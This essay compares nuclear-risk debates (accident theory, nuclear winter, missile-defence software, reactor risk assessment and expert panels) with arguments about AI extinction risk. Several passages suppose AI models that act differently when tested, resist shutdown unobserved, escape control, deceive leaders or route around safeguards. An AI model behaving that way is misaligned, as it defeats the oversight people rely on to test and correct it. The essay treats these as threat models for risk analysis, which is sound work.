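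Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed in 1984, is more pessimistic. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody expected. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving people little time to step in. Backups can make matters worse because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks.

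American nuclear forces looked like a good case for high reliability theory. They had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and they had never started an accidental war. But Sagan found many close calls in the records, including several from the Cuban missile crisis:

- On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at a base in Wisconsin triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The intruder was a bear.
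- On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared on their screens.

A backup also created a risk of false alarm. In the 1960s the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber in the air near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have thought the Soviet Union had attacked.

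Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory better than its rival, high reliability theory. Organisations often failed to learn, partly because people hid mistakes to protect themselves. The training tape in 1979 caused much the same error as the test tape had in 1962. A defender of high reliability theory could reply that somebody caught the error each time, as safeguards are meant to ensure. Near misses cannot show how much was due to the safeguards and how much to luck.

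Sagan's work helps explain why many nuclear specialists ask who will use an AI system, how quickly, and with what checks, before they ask about its goals. Adding AI to a warning system makes the system more complex, and letting the AI trigger the next step automatically makes the system more tightly coupled. Both would be true even if the AI did exactly what its designers wanted.

### What would AI researchers add?

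AI researchers could accept everything in Sagan's account and still think that AI creates new problems. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, which a faulty radar does not do. A long record of good test results may therefore be weaker evidence of reliability for an AI system than for a radar.

AI can also weaken backups. If two independent warning systems each raise a false alarm for one confusing signal in 100, both will do so for only one in 10,000. But two copies of the same model may misread the same signals, so both could raise a false alarm for as many as one in 100. Commanders might then mistake the second alarm for independent confirmation.

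The biggest danger to add would be AI that acts from outside the chain of command. A ban on AI in nuclear command would help with some dangers but do little about others.

| Danger | Would keeping AI out of nuclear command prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A model misreads radar data and reports an attack | Yes |
| A military AI destroys a satellite that nuclear forces need | No |
| People use AI to fake evidence of an enemy attack | No |
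| An escaped AI breaks into launch systems | Not by itself, though separating those systems from other networks would help |
| An escaped AI deceives a leader into ordering a launch | No |
| An escaped AI kills people without using nuclear weapons | No |

Nuclear specialists have useful experience with several of these dangers. An officer who asks for independent confirmation before believing a warning may catch a false one, whether it comes from a faulty model, a foreign spy or an escaped AI. Confirming warnings would not help against an AI that attacked people by some other means. AI researchers who expect such an attack want protection to start where companies train and run the models.

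## Did evidence end the disputes over nuclear winter and missile-defence software?

Evidence narrowed the dispute over nuclear winter without ending it, and it never settled whether software could run a missile shield. Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the Earth, more than forty years after the idea appeared. The United States gave up its plan for a space-based shield before anyone could find out whether the software would work. In both disputes, newcomers brought nuclear planners a kind of argument the planners had little practice judging, and AI researchers are doing the same now. Physicists settled an older question, whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, much more easily because they all trusted the same theory.

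### Would smoke from burning cities cool the Earth?

Nuclear winter is the long period of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The idea grew out of research on volcanoes. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues had calculated how much the dust from a large eruption should cool the planet. Sagan (1983) reports in *Nuclear Winter* that the calculated cooling, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. Sagan's group then worked with Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years, so planners could not dismiss the whole group as outsiders.

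Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) applied the volcano models to nuclear war in a paper called *Nuclear winter*. Their argument was a chain of causes:

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities and forests.
2. The fires produce soot, which absorbs sunlight very well.
3. Hot air carries some of the soot into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out.
4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the ground gets colder.
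5. Harvests fail, and people starve even in countries that took no part in the war.

The nuclear winter hypothesis was partly a claim about extinction from the start. In many of the nuclear wars that Turco and colleagues simulated, smoke and dust encircled the Earth within two weeks. Daylight could fall to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. The researchers called these results "necessarily imprecise". According to NASA's summary of their paper, many species, including humans, might not survive a war of more than 5,000 megatons.

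In a separate article on policy, Sagan (1983) also wrote that governments had to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time. Critics distrusted the combination of science, politics and publicity. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, describes how the group presented its findings to the press at a conference weeks before the first journal article appeared.

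Estimates of nuclear winter's severity changed when climate scientists used better models. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model that included the heat stored in the oceans and let rain remove some of the smoke. It showed much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter. They thought human extinction extremely unlikely but still expected serious damage to harvests. Both groups accepted climate models as evidence, so a better model could change the debate.

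In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, which provided a partial test of the nuclear winter theory. Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia. The sky over the Gulf went dark and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asian harvests were not damaged. Sagan later admitted the mistake. The fires showed that he had been too confident about how smoke rises, but they could not settle what would happen after a nuclear war, because hundreds of separate oil fires in a desert do not heat the air in the same way as a burning city.

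Researchers have argued ever since about how high the smoke would rise. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Alan Robock, the climate scientist who later signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, replied with colleagues that the group had modelled an area with too little to burn. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites two findings that support Robock's side. A 2019 study by Coupe and colleagues redid the 1983 work with an updated war scenario and modern climate models and again found a nuclear winter, and satellites showed smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rising through the stratosphere as sunlight warmed it. But Coupe and colleagues assumed how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which is what the Los Alamos group disputes.

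### Which step is still uncertain?

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the whole chain. Their committee ran no simulations of its own. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), concludes that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and their emissions, and about how people and economies would respond.

The smoke's effect depends heavily on how high it rises. Soot in the lower atmosphere usually falls or washes out within weeks, while soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years. To estimate how much soot reaches the stratosphere, researchers multiply several uncertain quantities. The table shows an invented example with 100 nuclear explosions over cities.

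| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area that burns around each explosion | 20 km² | 60 km² | 3 |
| Fuel on each square kilometre | 10,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes | 3 |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Soot from each tonne of burned fuel | 10 kg | 20 kg | 2 |
| Share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **4,000 tonnes** | **2.3 million tonnes** | **576** |

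Two careful researchers could disagree by only a factor of two or three about most of these quantities and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of almost 600. If they agreed on the share that reaches the stratosphere, the gap would shrink to a factor of 36.

The National Academies committee explains why these quantities are hard to estimate. Modern cities contain different materials from the cities that burned in the past, and researchers know less about the fuel in cities than in forests. They do not know how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or whether firefighters could help after an attack. Current models often cannot predict how high the smoke from an intense city fire would rise, and nobody knows how much soot would wash out as it rose.

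Human choices add more uncertainty. Many older studies imagined wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have ready to use. Some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, though the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed that future studies model four scenarios, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and asked government agencies to have different research groups run the same cases and compare their results. Committee members also urged researchers to study the range of possible outcomes rather than just the extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Even after the review, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) included the phrase "scientists are divided" in its title.

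The argument that AI could cause extinction is also a chain of steps. Nobody can safely test the whole chain, and small disagreements about each step can multiply into a huge one. The 1986 reappraisal is a useful precedent because Thompson and Schneider rejected the claim of extinction but still took the danger seriously. RAND's analysts took much the same position on AI.

The comparison fails in other ways. Soot obeys fixed physical laws, so a good measurement from a wildfire remains useful for decades, whereas a test result for an AI model may be out of date within months. However, AI researchers can run the actual systems they worry about thousands of times a day, while nuclear winter researchers cannot burn a city to test their predictions.

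### Why did planners leave out fire?

Nuclear planners had neglected fire long before climate scientists began studying the smoke it would produce. In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden examines why the US government calculated blast damage for half a century but left fire damage out of its war plans. Fire from a nuclear weapon could extend two to five times farther than blast, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. A circle two to five times as wide covers 4 to 25 times the area. By ignoring fire, the government underestimated the destruction and built far more warheads than its own plans required.

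Eden, a researcher at Stanford, traces the omission of fire to the Second World War. The US Air Force believed in precision bombing, the destruction of particular targets such as factories, so it paid experts to study what blast does to buildings. They became very good at predicting blast. Nobody made a similar effort on fire, so it continued to look too unpredictable to include. By the early 1990s researchers had developed ways to predict it, and planners nearly adopted them. Eden concludes that a highly professional organisation can misunderstand the world by concentrating on what it already does well.

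In a hostile review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) accuses her of seeing a conspiracy where there was only inertia, and points out that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires before the 1980s. He also objects that her opening example, a 100-kiloton bomb that explodes on the ground at the Pentagon, makes fire look more important than it would be. A skilled planner would normally set off the bomb in the air, where the blast reaches much farther. He adds that blast destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire did.

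The objection about height is a good one, and it makes the two-to-five-times figure less certain for real war plans. But Zimmerman's own explanation, that overworked officials kept doing what they knew how to do, is close to Eden's. The lack of reliable fire calculations before the 1980s doesn't refute Eden either, because she asks why nobody developed them sooner.

AI companies could make the same mistake. Testing whether a model answers questions about pathogens is much easier than testing whether it would resist a shutdown when nobody is watching. If a company's safety report covers only the dangers its staff can measure, readers may assume the others are small. Nuclear specialists who demand numbers before they discuss a danger run the same risk.

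But planners' neglect of fire does not show that experts are wrong about everything they leave out. Hiroshima had burned, so everyone knew that nuclear weapons start fires, and the only questions were how far the fires would spread and whether to count them. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control, so AI researchers still have to show that this could happen at all.

### Could anyone trust the software for a missile shield?

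In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons on the ground and in orbit. Computers would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit.

The programme's managers recruited a panel of nine scientists to advise them on the computing. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985, saying that nobody would ever be able to program the system reliably, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research.

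*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer puts slightly more weight on a bridge, it bends slightly more, so a few tests reveal a lot about the loads in between. A program can work for one input and fail completely for an almost identical one. To be certain that it works, testers would need to try every combination of conditions, and there are far too many. For example, 50 conditions that can each be true or false have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A computer that checked a million per second would take about 36 years.

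Programmers nonetheless make software reliable by watching it in real use and repairing it. Parnas recalled that programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to fix programs, and that soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls. Programmers could not do this with a missile shield. Its designers could not know in advance what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like or which of their own satellites would survive. They could not test it against a realistic nuclear attack, and a real war would be over before anyone could correct an error. Parnas argued that even if the software happened to be right, nobody could have good reason to believe it was.

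Other computer specialists disagreed. One reply, a July 1985 draft titled *Computing for SDI*, survives in the files of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The draft argues that no principle of computer science limits the size of a reliable program, and that programmers could test the software in simulations harsher than a real war and prove parts of it correct mathematically. It also cites the telephone company AT&T, whose enormous switching program worked when engineers turned it on, though they had never tested it from end to end.

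These are serious replies, but a simulation contains only the decoys its designers thought of. Similarly, a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the enemy correctly.

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, proposed changing the shield's design. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software would be feasible within several years if the parts of the shield worked fairly independently. Engineers could then judge the whole system by testing small pieces. In the example above, if they could split the 50 conditions into five groups of ten that never affected one another, they would need only 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 tests. The disagreement with Parnas was therefore about whether the pieces would stay independent when an enemy attacked all of them at once.

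Some of the disagreement came from judging the shield against different goals. Parnas judged it by Reagan's promise, which required extremely high confidence. The McCarthy draft says that a shield does not have to be perfect to deter an attack, and the Eastport Study Group expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less certain of success. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *SDI* (1988) that the programme's managers had never adopted a leakproof shield as their goal, although many people believed they had.

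Agreeing on the more modest goal did not end the dispute. Parnas sat on the panel that advised the Office of Technology Assessment, alongside physicists and people from the defence industry. The Office found a "significant probability" that the shield would fail catastrophically when first used in war, which it defined as losing at least 90 percent of its performance. A shield designed to stop 80 percent of 2,000 warheads would normally let 400 through, but after such a failure it would stop only 8 percent and let 1,840 through. The programme's managers replied that they could test the software well enough, and that the military had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defences without fully testing either.

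### Why did physicists get more attention?

Physicists attacked the programme on different grounds. In 1987 the American Physical Society published *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, a study of lasers and particle beams as weapons by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues. It reported that most of the crucial parts needed to become at least a hundred times better. For example, one type of laser had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules, while a ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, 10,000 times as much. The study estimated that it would take at least another decade of research to decide whether such weapons could work. It listed software reliability among the important problems but did not discuss it in detail.

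Rebecca Slayton, a specialist in technology policy, has studied why arguments like these carried more weight than arguments about software. In the 1950s, the government's leading science advisers knew that missile defence would depend on fast computers. But they were mostly physicists with no method for analysing the risks of computing, so they analysed radar and missiles instead. When computer specialists objected to a missile-defence plan in the late 1960s, supporters easily dismissed them as pessimists, according to Science Codex's *Who Speaks For Science?*. By the 1980s, computer science was an established field and its experts had more authority.

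The kind of argument mattered as well as the status of the people making it. Physicists could calculate what an ideal laser would achieve and compare the result with what the shield needed. Computer specialists had to discuss complicated, faulty systems, and Slayton describes in *Disciplining Technopolitics* how they appealed to common sense. Their argument was easy to follow because most people have seen a computer go wrong, but it included no number that officials could compare with the physicists' figures.

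Slayton's explanation needs two qualifications. First, the Reagan administration had asked Parnas for advice on the software problem before he resigned, although *The problem of missile defence* (Webber, 2014), a review of Slayton's book, says it disregarded the problem until then. *Arguments that Count* (Cimbala, 2014) notes that Slayton herself found that software was the main computing challenge in the Defense Department's earliest studies of the shield. The resignation therefore probably did more to inform the public than the programme's managers. Second, physics did not produce agreement either. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos disputed the 1987 study on ten technical points, and two of the study's leaders answered each one in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987).

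Nobody ever built the shield, so it never faced the test that Parnas said was missing. Smaller defences have provided some evidence. Slayton recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* that the Patriot system hit all six of its targets on a test range but missed at least 28 of 29 Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. One miss killed 28 Americans at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The designers had expected the computer to run for a few hours at a time, but it had been on for days and its clock had drifted. It counted time in tenths of a second, which a binary computer cannot store exactly, and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After 100 hours the error was:

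0.000000095 × 10 × 3,600 × 100 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack. In 2003, by the Army's count, an improved Patriot destroyed all nine missiles it needed to stop, but it also shot down two allied aircraft. This record supports Parnas's view that software becomes reliable through use and repair. It also supports his critics to some extent, because the later system worked against missiles.

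### Is AI like the missile shield?

Of these disputes, the one about missile-defence software resembles the AI dispute most closely, but there are important differences.

| | Missile-defence software | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| How engineers make it | They write the instructions | They train a model, so nobody has written its behaviour line by line |
| What they can test | Simulations and separate parts | The actual model, many times, though it may detect the test |
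| Whether they can repair it in use | Not during a nuclear war | Usually, but perhaps not after a loss of control |
| Who might defeat it | An enemy with new decoys | People who misuse it, and possibly the model itself |
| What happens if it fails | The enemy's missiles get through | The AI system may itself cause the harm |

AI researchers who worry about losing control of AI can use much of Parnas's argument. Good test results do not prove that a model will behave well in an untested situation, especially if people would get only one chance to get it right. A nuclear specialist who accepted this argument about the missile shield should take it seriously when it is applied to AI.

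However, Parnas showed that people could not trust the shield, and did not need to show that it would fail. The same argument shows that people cannot be sure an advanced AI system is safe. It does not show that the system would try to escape, let alone kill everyone, so a sceptic can accept Parnas's reasoning and still think human extinction very unlikely.

Governments also face a different choice with AI. The United States could avoid relying on untrustworthy software by not building the shield, although its cities would remain exposed to Soviet missiles. But companies are already selling AI models to huge numbers of people, and a government that stops its own companies cannot be sure that foreign companies will stop too.

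### Why was the burning atmosphere easier to settle?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would destroy the world. The explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

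Physicists could reduce the danger of a bomb igniting the atmosphere to one comparison, because the reaction would spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Los Alamos physicists wrote up a detailed version of the calculation in 1946. Where they were unsure of a figure, they deliberately chose one that exaggerated the danger, assuming, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei would react almost whenever they collided. Even at the most dangerous temperature they considered, the air lost energy about 1.6 times as fast as fusion produced it. Heating enough air to that temperature would also have required completely burning well over a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

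Bethe said in 1991 that physicists had ruled out the danger before the first atomic test in July 1945. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets at the test on whether it would end all life. The physicists who wrote the 1946 calculation were slightly more cautious. They called the argument complex and the experimental evidence poor, and recommended further work.

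In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater actually contains. Anyone with the right training could check the calculation, whatever they thought of nuclear weapons.

AI researchers have no such comparison for extinction as a whole. No accepted theory gives the rate at which a model becomes dangerous or the rate at which people can correct it, and no known worst case covers everything a more capable system might do. Such a system might also look for a way around a safety calculation, which the air Teller and Bethe studied could not do.

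RAND's analysts addressed a small part of the problem when they argued that the world has too few warheads to kill everyone. A nuclear specialist and an AI researcher can check that reasoning together, but they have no equivalent way to put an upper limit on how many people an AI could deceive or what it might do once it had control.

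## How did reactor safety experts handle disagreement about rare accidents?

Reactor engineers estimated the danger of a meltdown by working through the combinations in which a plant's thousands of parts can fail, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. There were too many combinations to settle the question with a single comparison, as physicists had done when they asked whether the atmosphere could ignite. The method proved good at finding a plant's weak points but much worse at giving a trustworthy figure for the overall risk. When experts later disagreed about the earthquakes that might hit the same plants, regulators and industry funded a procedure that records the range of expert opinion without forcing agreement. AI researchers have begun to borrow from this work, though an AI system, unlike a reactor part, might look for a way around its safeguards.

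### How does probabilistic risk assessment work?

Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, such as a stuck valve or a careless operator. If analysts know how often the parts of a system fail, they can use these diagrams to estimate how often the whole system will fail, even if it never has.

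Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a cooling pipe breaks. Either of two emergency pumps can keep the core cool, and each fails to start one time in 100. The event tree has three endings.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first pump works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Core stays cool |
| The first pump fails and the second works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0000099 | Core stays cool |
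| Both pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0000001 | Core melts |

The chance of a core melt is 1 in 10 million a year. Nobody could confirm that figure by waiting for melts to happen, but pumps fail often enough for operators to count the failures.

The multiplication is only correct if the pumps fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a maintenance crew has made the same mistake on both pumps, the yearly chance of a melt becomes:

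0.001 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0000011

The risk is now 11 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared mistake. If the same crew could disable all three pumps, adding a third pump would reduce the risk by only about 9 percent, though engineers who ignored shared causes would calculate that it made the plant 100 times safer. Having a different crew maintain each pump would help much more.

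### Early attempts

General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for American bombs. In 1953 its head of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, and estimating the chance of each. Eight months later, the company gave up on getting realistic figures. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the staff struggled to imagine every way a reactor could fail, and that the statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's fields.

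The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study in 1957 of the damage a major accident could do. The commission had no way to calculate how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused even to guess, because any figure would imply that the probability could be known. Critics of P(doom) now make a similar objection.

A 1965 update estimated even worse consequences because reactors had become larger. A contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year, a range spanning a factor of 100 million. The commission did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study instead.

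### What did the Reactor Safety Study claim?

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study. He warned at the start that a lack of data might make the results inaccurate. About 60 people worked on it over three years and examined two plants in detail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in January 1975, published the results that October.

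The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, this meant one melt every 200 years on average. The study estimated that the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody. Its summary compared the risk with more familiar dangers.

| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
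|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Drowning | 1 in 30,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

The summary also estimated that a reactor accident was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker.

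These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that one severe but very unlikely accident would cause 170 cancers a year among ten million exposed people, mostly over a few decades, so the total could reach thousands.

There was too little operating experience to confirm the study's headline figure. American reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record suggests only that a reactor's yearly chance of a melt was below 3/200, or 1.5 percent, which is 300 times the study's estimate. Yet the study claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five in either direction.

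### What did the Lewis review find?

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. The NRC chose past critics, past defenders and people who had taken neither side.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities from Rasmussen's team were too high or too low. But they were sure the stated margins of error were too small, because data were often missing and the team had not dealt properly with failures that share a cause.

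Some of the statistics were also poor. To estimate how often a reactor would fail to shut down, the team took the geometric mean of two figures for the chance of a shared failure, one a million times larger than the other. If the figures were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, this would give 1 in a million, which differs from each by a factor of a thousand. The reviewers also thought the lower figure was irrelevant.

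A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama exposed another mistake. In March 1975 it damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled several safety systems at once. The last four pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared supply of compressed air had run out. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that had just used up a full tank in 250 miles roughly a one in seven chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

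The study also had errors that made reactors look more dangerous. It took little account of people's ability to improvise, although the staff at Browns Ferry had saved the reactor partly by using a pump meant for another purpose. The reviewers could not work out whether the errors cancelled out. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

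Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk estimate was probably 12 times too high, so reactors were safer than the study claimed. But it agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, and found the margins of error too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, told Congress in a statement that the figure for overall risk was unreliable. However, the commission supported wider use of risk assessment itself. Its staff could use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to estimate the absolute chance of a failure unless they had enough data.

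### How did Three Mile Island rescue the method?

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The regular pumps failed, and the backup pumps did not deliver water. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread their unclear instruments and turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

Rasmussen's team warned that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, when most engineers worried more about large pipe breaks. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was not acting on this finding. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen the exact sequence of events, though, and had studied a different reactor design.

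In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, agency historian Thomas Wellock describes risk assessment as dead for the two months before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident's investigators then recommended using it more. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing plants, judging new designs and deciding what to inspect.

The accident did not prove that the figure of 1 in 20,000 was right. At that rate, even 500 reactor-years of operation would have had only about a 2.5 percent chance of including a melt. At five times that rate, the upper end of the study's own range, the chance would have been about 12 percent. One accident is too little evidence to choose between the two rates. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review who later ran the NRC's research office, now thinks the study's frequencies were more or less right, according to Bartel, but Budnitz is partly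 judging his own field.

Wellock thinks risk assessment became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. Engineers could then use it to find what to fix. An estimate of AI risk could be similarly useful, because the steps behind an unreliable figure may still show developers where to add a safeguard.

### Why did two earthquake studies disagree?

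An earthquake can disable many safety systems at once, so engineers need to know how hard the ground under a plant might shake. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and geologists are not sure what causes them there. In the late 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, both used panels of experts in major studies of the region. Their results for the same plants could differ greatly.

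The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, seven specialists chaired by Budnitz, to review such studies and recommend a better method. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that the differences came from procedure rather than technical matters. If analysts gave every expert equal weight, for example, one unusual opinion could determine the result.

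Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000.

| How the analyst combines the estimates | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Take the middle estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average them with equal weights | About 1 in 4,800 |
| Average them, but give the fifth expert a weight of 1 in 100 | About 1 in 50,000 |

The experts' opinions are the same in every row, but the highest answer is about 20 times the lowest. An engineer who saw only the final figures might think two panels disagreed about geology when the only difference was their arithmetic.

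Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the most destructive intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, weighting every expert equally would have given this opinion a fifth of the influence, although hardly anyone else in the field held it.

### How does the committee's procedure work?

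Earlier studies had often confused the experts about what they were supposed to do. The committee separated three roles:

- A proponent argues for a particular model or interpretation.
- An evaluator weighs all the competing interpretations, including their own.
- An integrator estimates how opinion is spread across all the scientists who know the subject well.

In the most thorough version, a small team runs workshops, interviews each expert and takes responsibility for the result. Outside proponents may defend their models, but the panel members act as evaluators and give their own estimates. The panel members then act as integrators, estimating what the wider scientific community would conclude if it had studied the question. The team also asks people to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they accept it. This tests for misunderstanding much as the imitation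 game does, but without requiring anyone to pretend.

Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus. Experts might all believe the same model, or all assign the same probabilities to an uncertain quantity. They might also keep their different views but agree on a set of probabilities that represents the panel, or one that represents the whole scientific community. The committee aimed to represent the community, because scientists who disagree about earthquakes can often agree on how many of their colleagues hold each view. Even the expert with the unusual opinion might admit that only one specialist in a hundred shared it. The team could then give that opinion a weight of 1 in 100, as in the last row of the table, without declaring it wrong.

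The full procedure is expensive, so the committee also described three simpler versions, the simplest being a literature review. The team that runs the full version can reduce an expert's weight or, in rare cases, remove the expert, but it has to document its reasons and submit the study to outside reviewers. The National Research Council reviewed the committee's report and thought its most important message was that a study's quality depends on choosing experts wisely and leading their discussions well. A study that follows every step can still give a biased answer if its sponsor chooses a narrow panel.

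The committee expected the procedure to give stable results, but these can still be wrong. If most seismologists shared a mistake, two well-run panels would probably both repeat it. The procedure also depends on agreement about who belongs to the informed community. That agreement is easier to reach for earthquakes than for the risk of extinction from AI, where the result might change a great deal depending on whether the panel included reactor engineers or only people who build AI models.

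Budnitz and colleagues believed their approach would also work for subjects such as climate change and reactor safety, and analysts soon used it to study volcanic risk at a site in Nevada. The NRC has since published further guidance on the earthquake procedure.

### Can AI developers borrow these methods?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes applying them to the most capable AI models. Developers could use them to decide whether to release a model, and regulators could use them to check that a company had met its safety requirements.

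For example, a company might argue that releasing a model would not help terrorists make a pathogen because the model failed expert tests on the subject, filters would block dangerous questions, and staff could quickly withdraw the model if the tests and filters proved inadequate. A critic could attack each part separately. If anyone could download the model's weights, the company could not withdraw it and users might remove the filters, so the whole case would depend on the tests.

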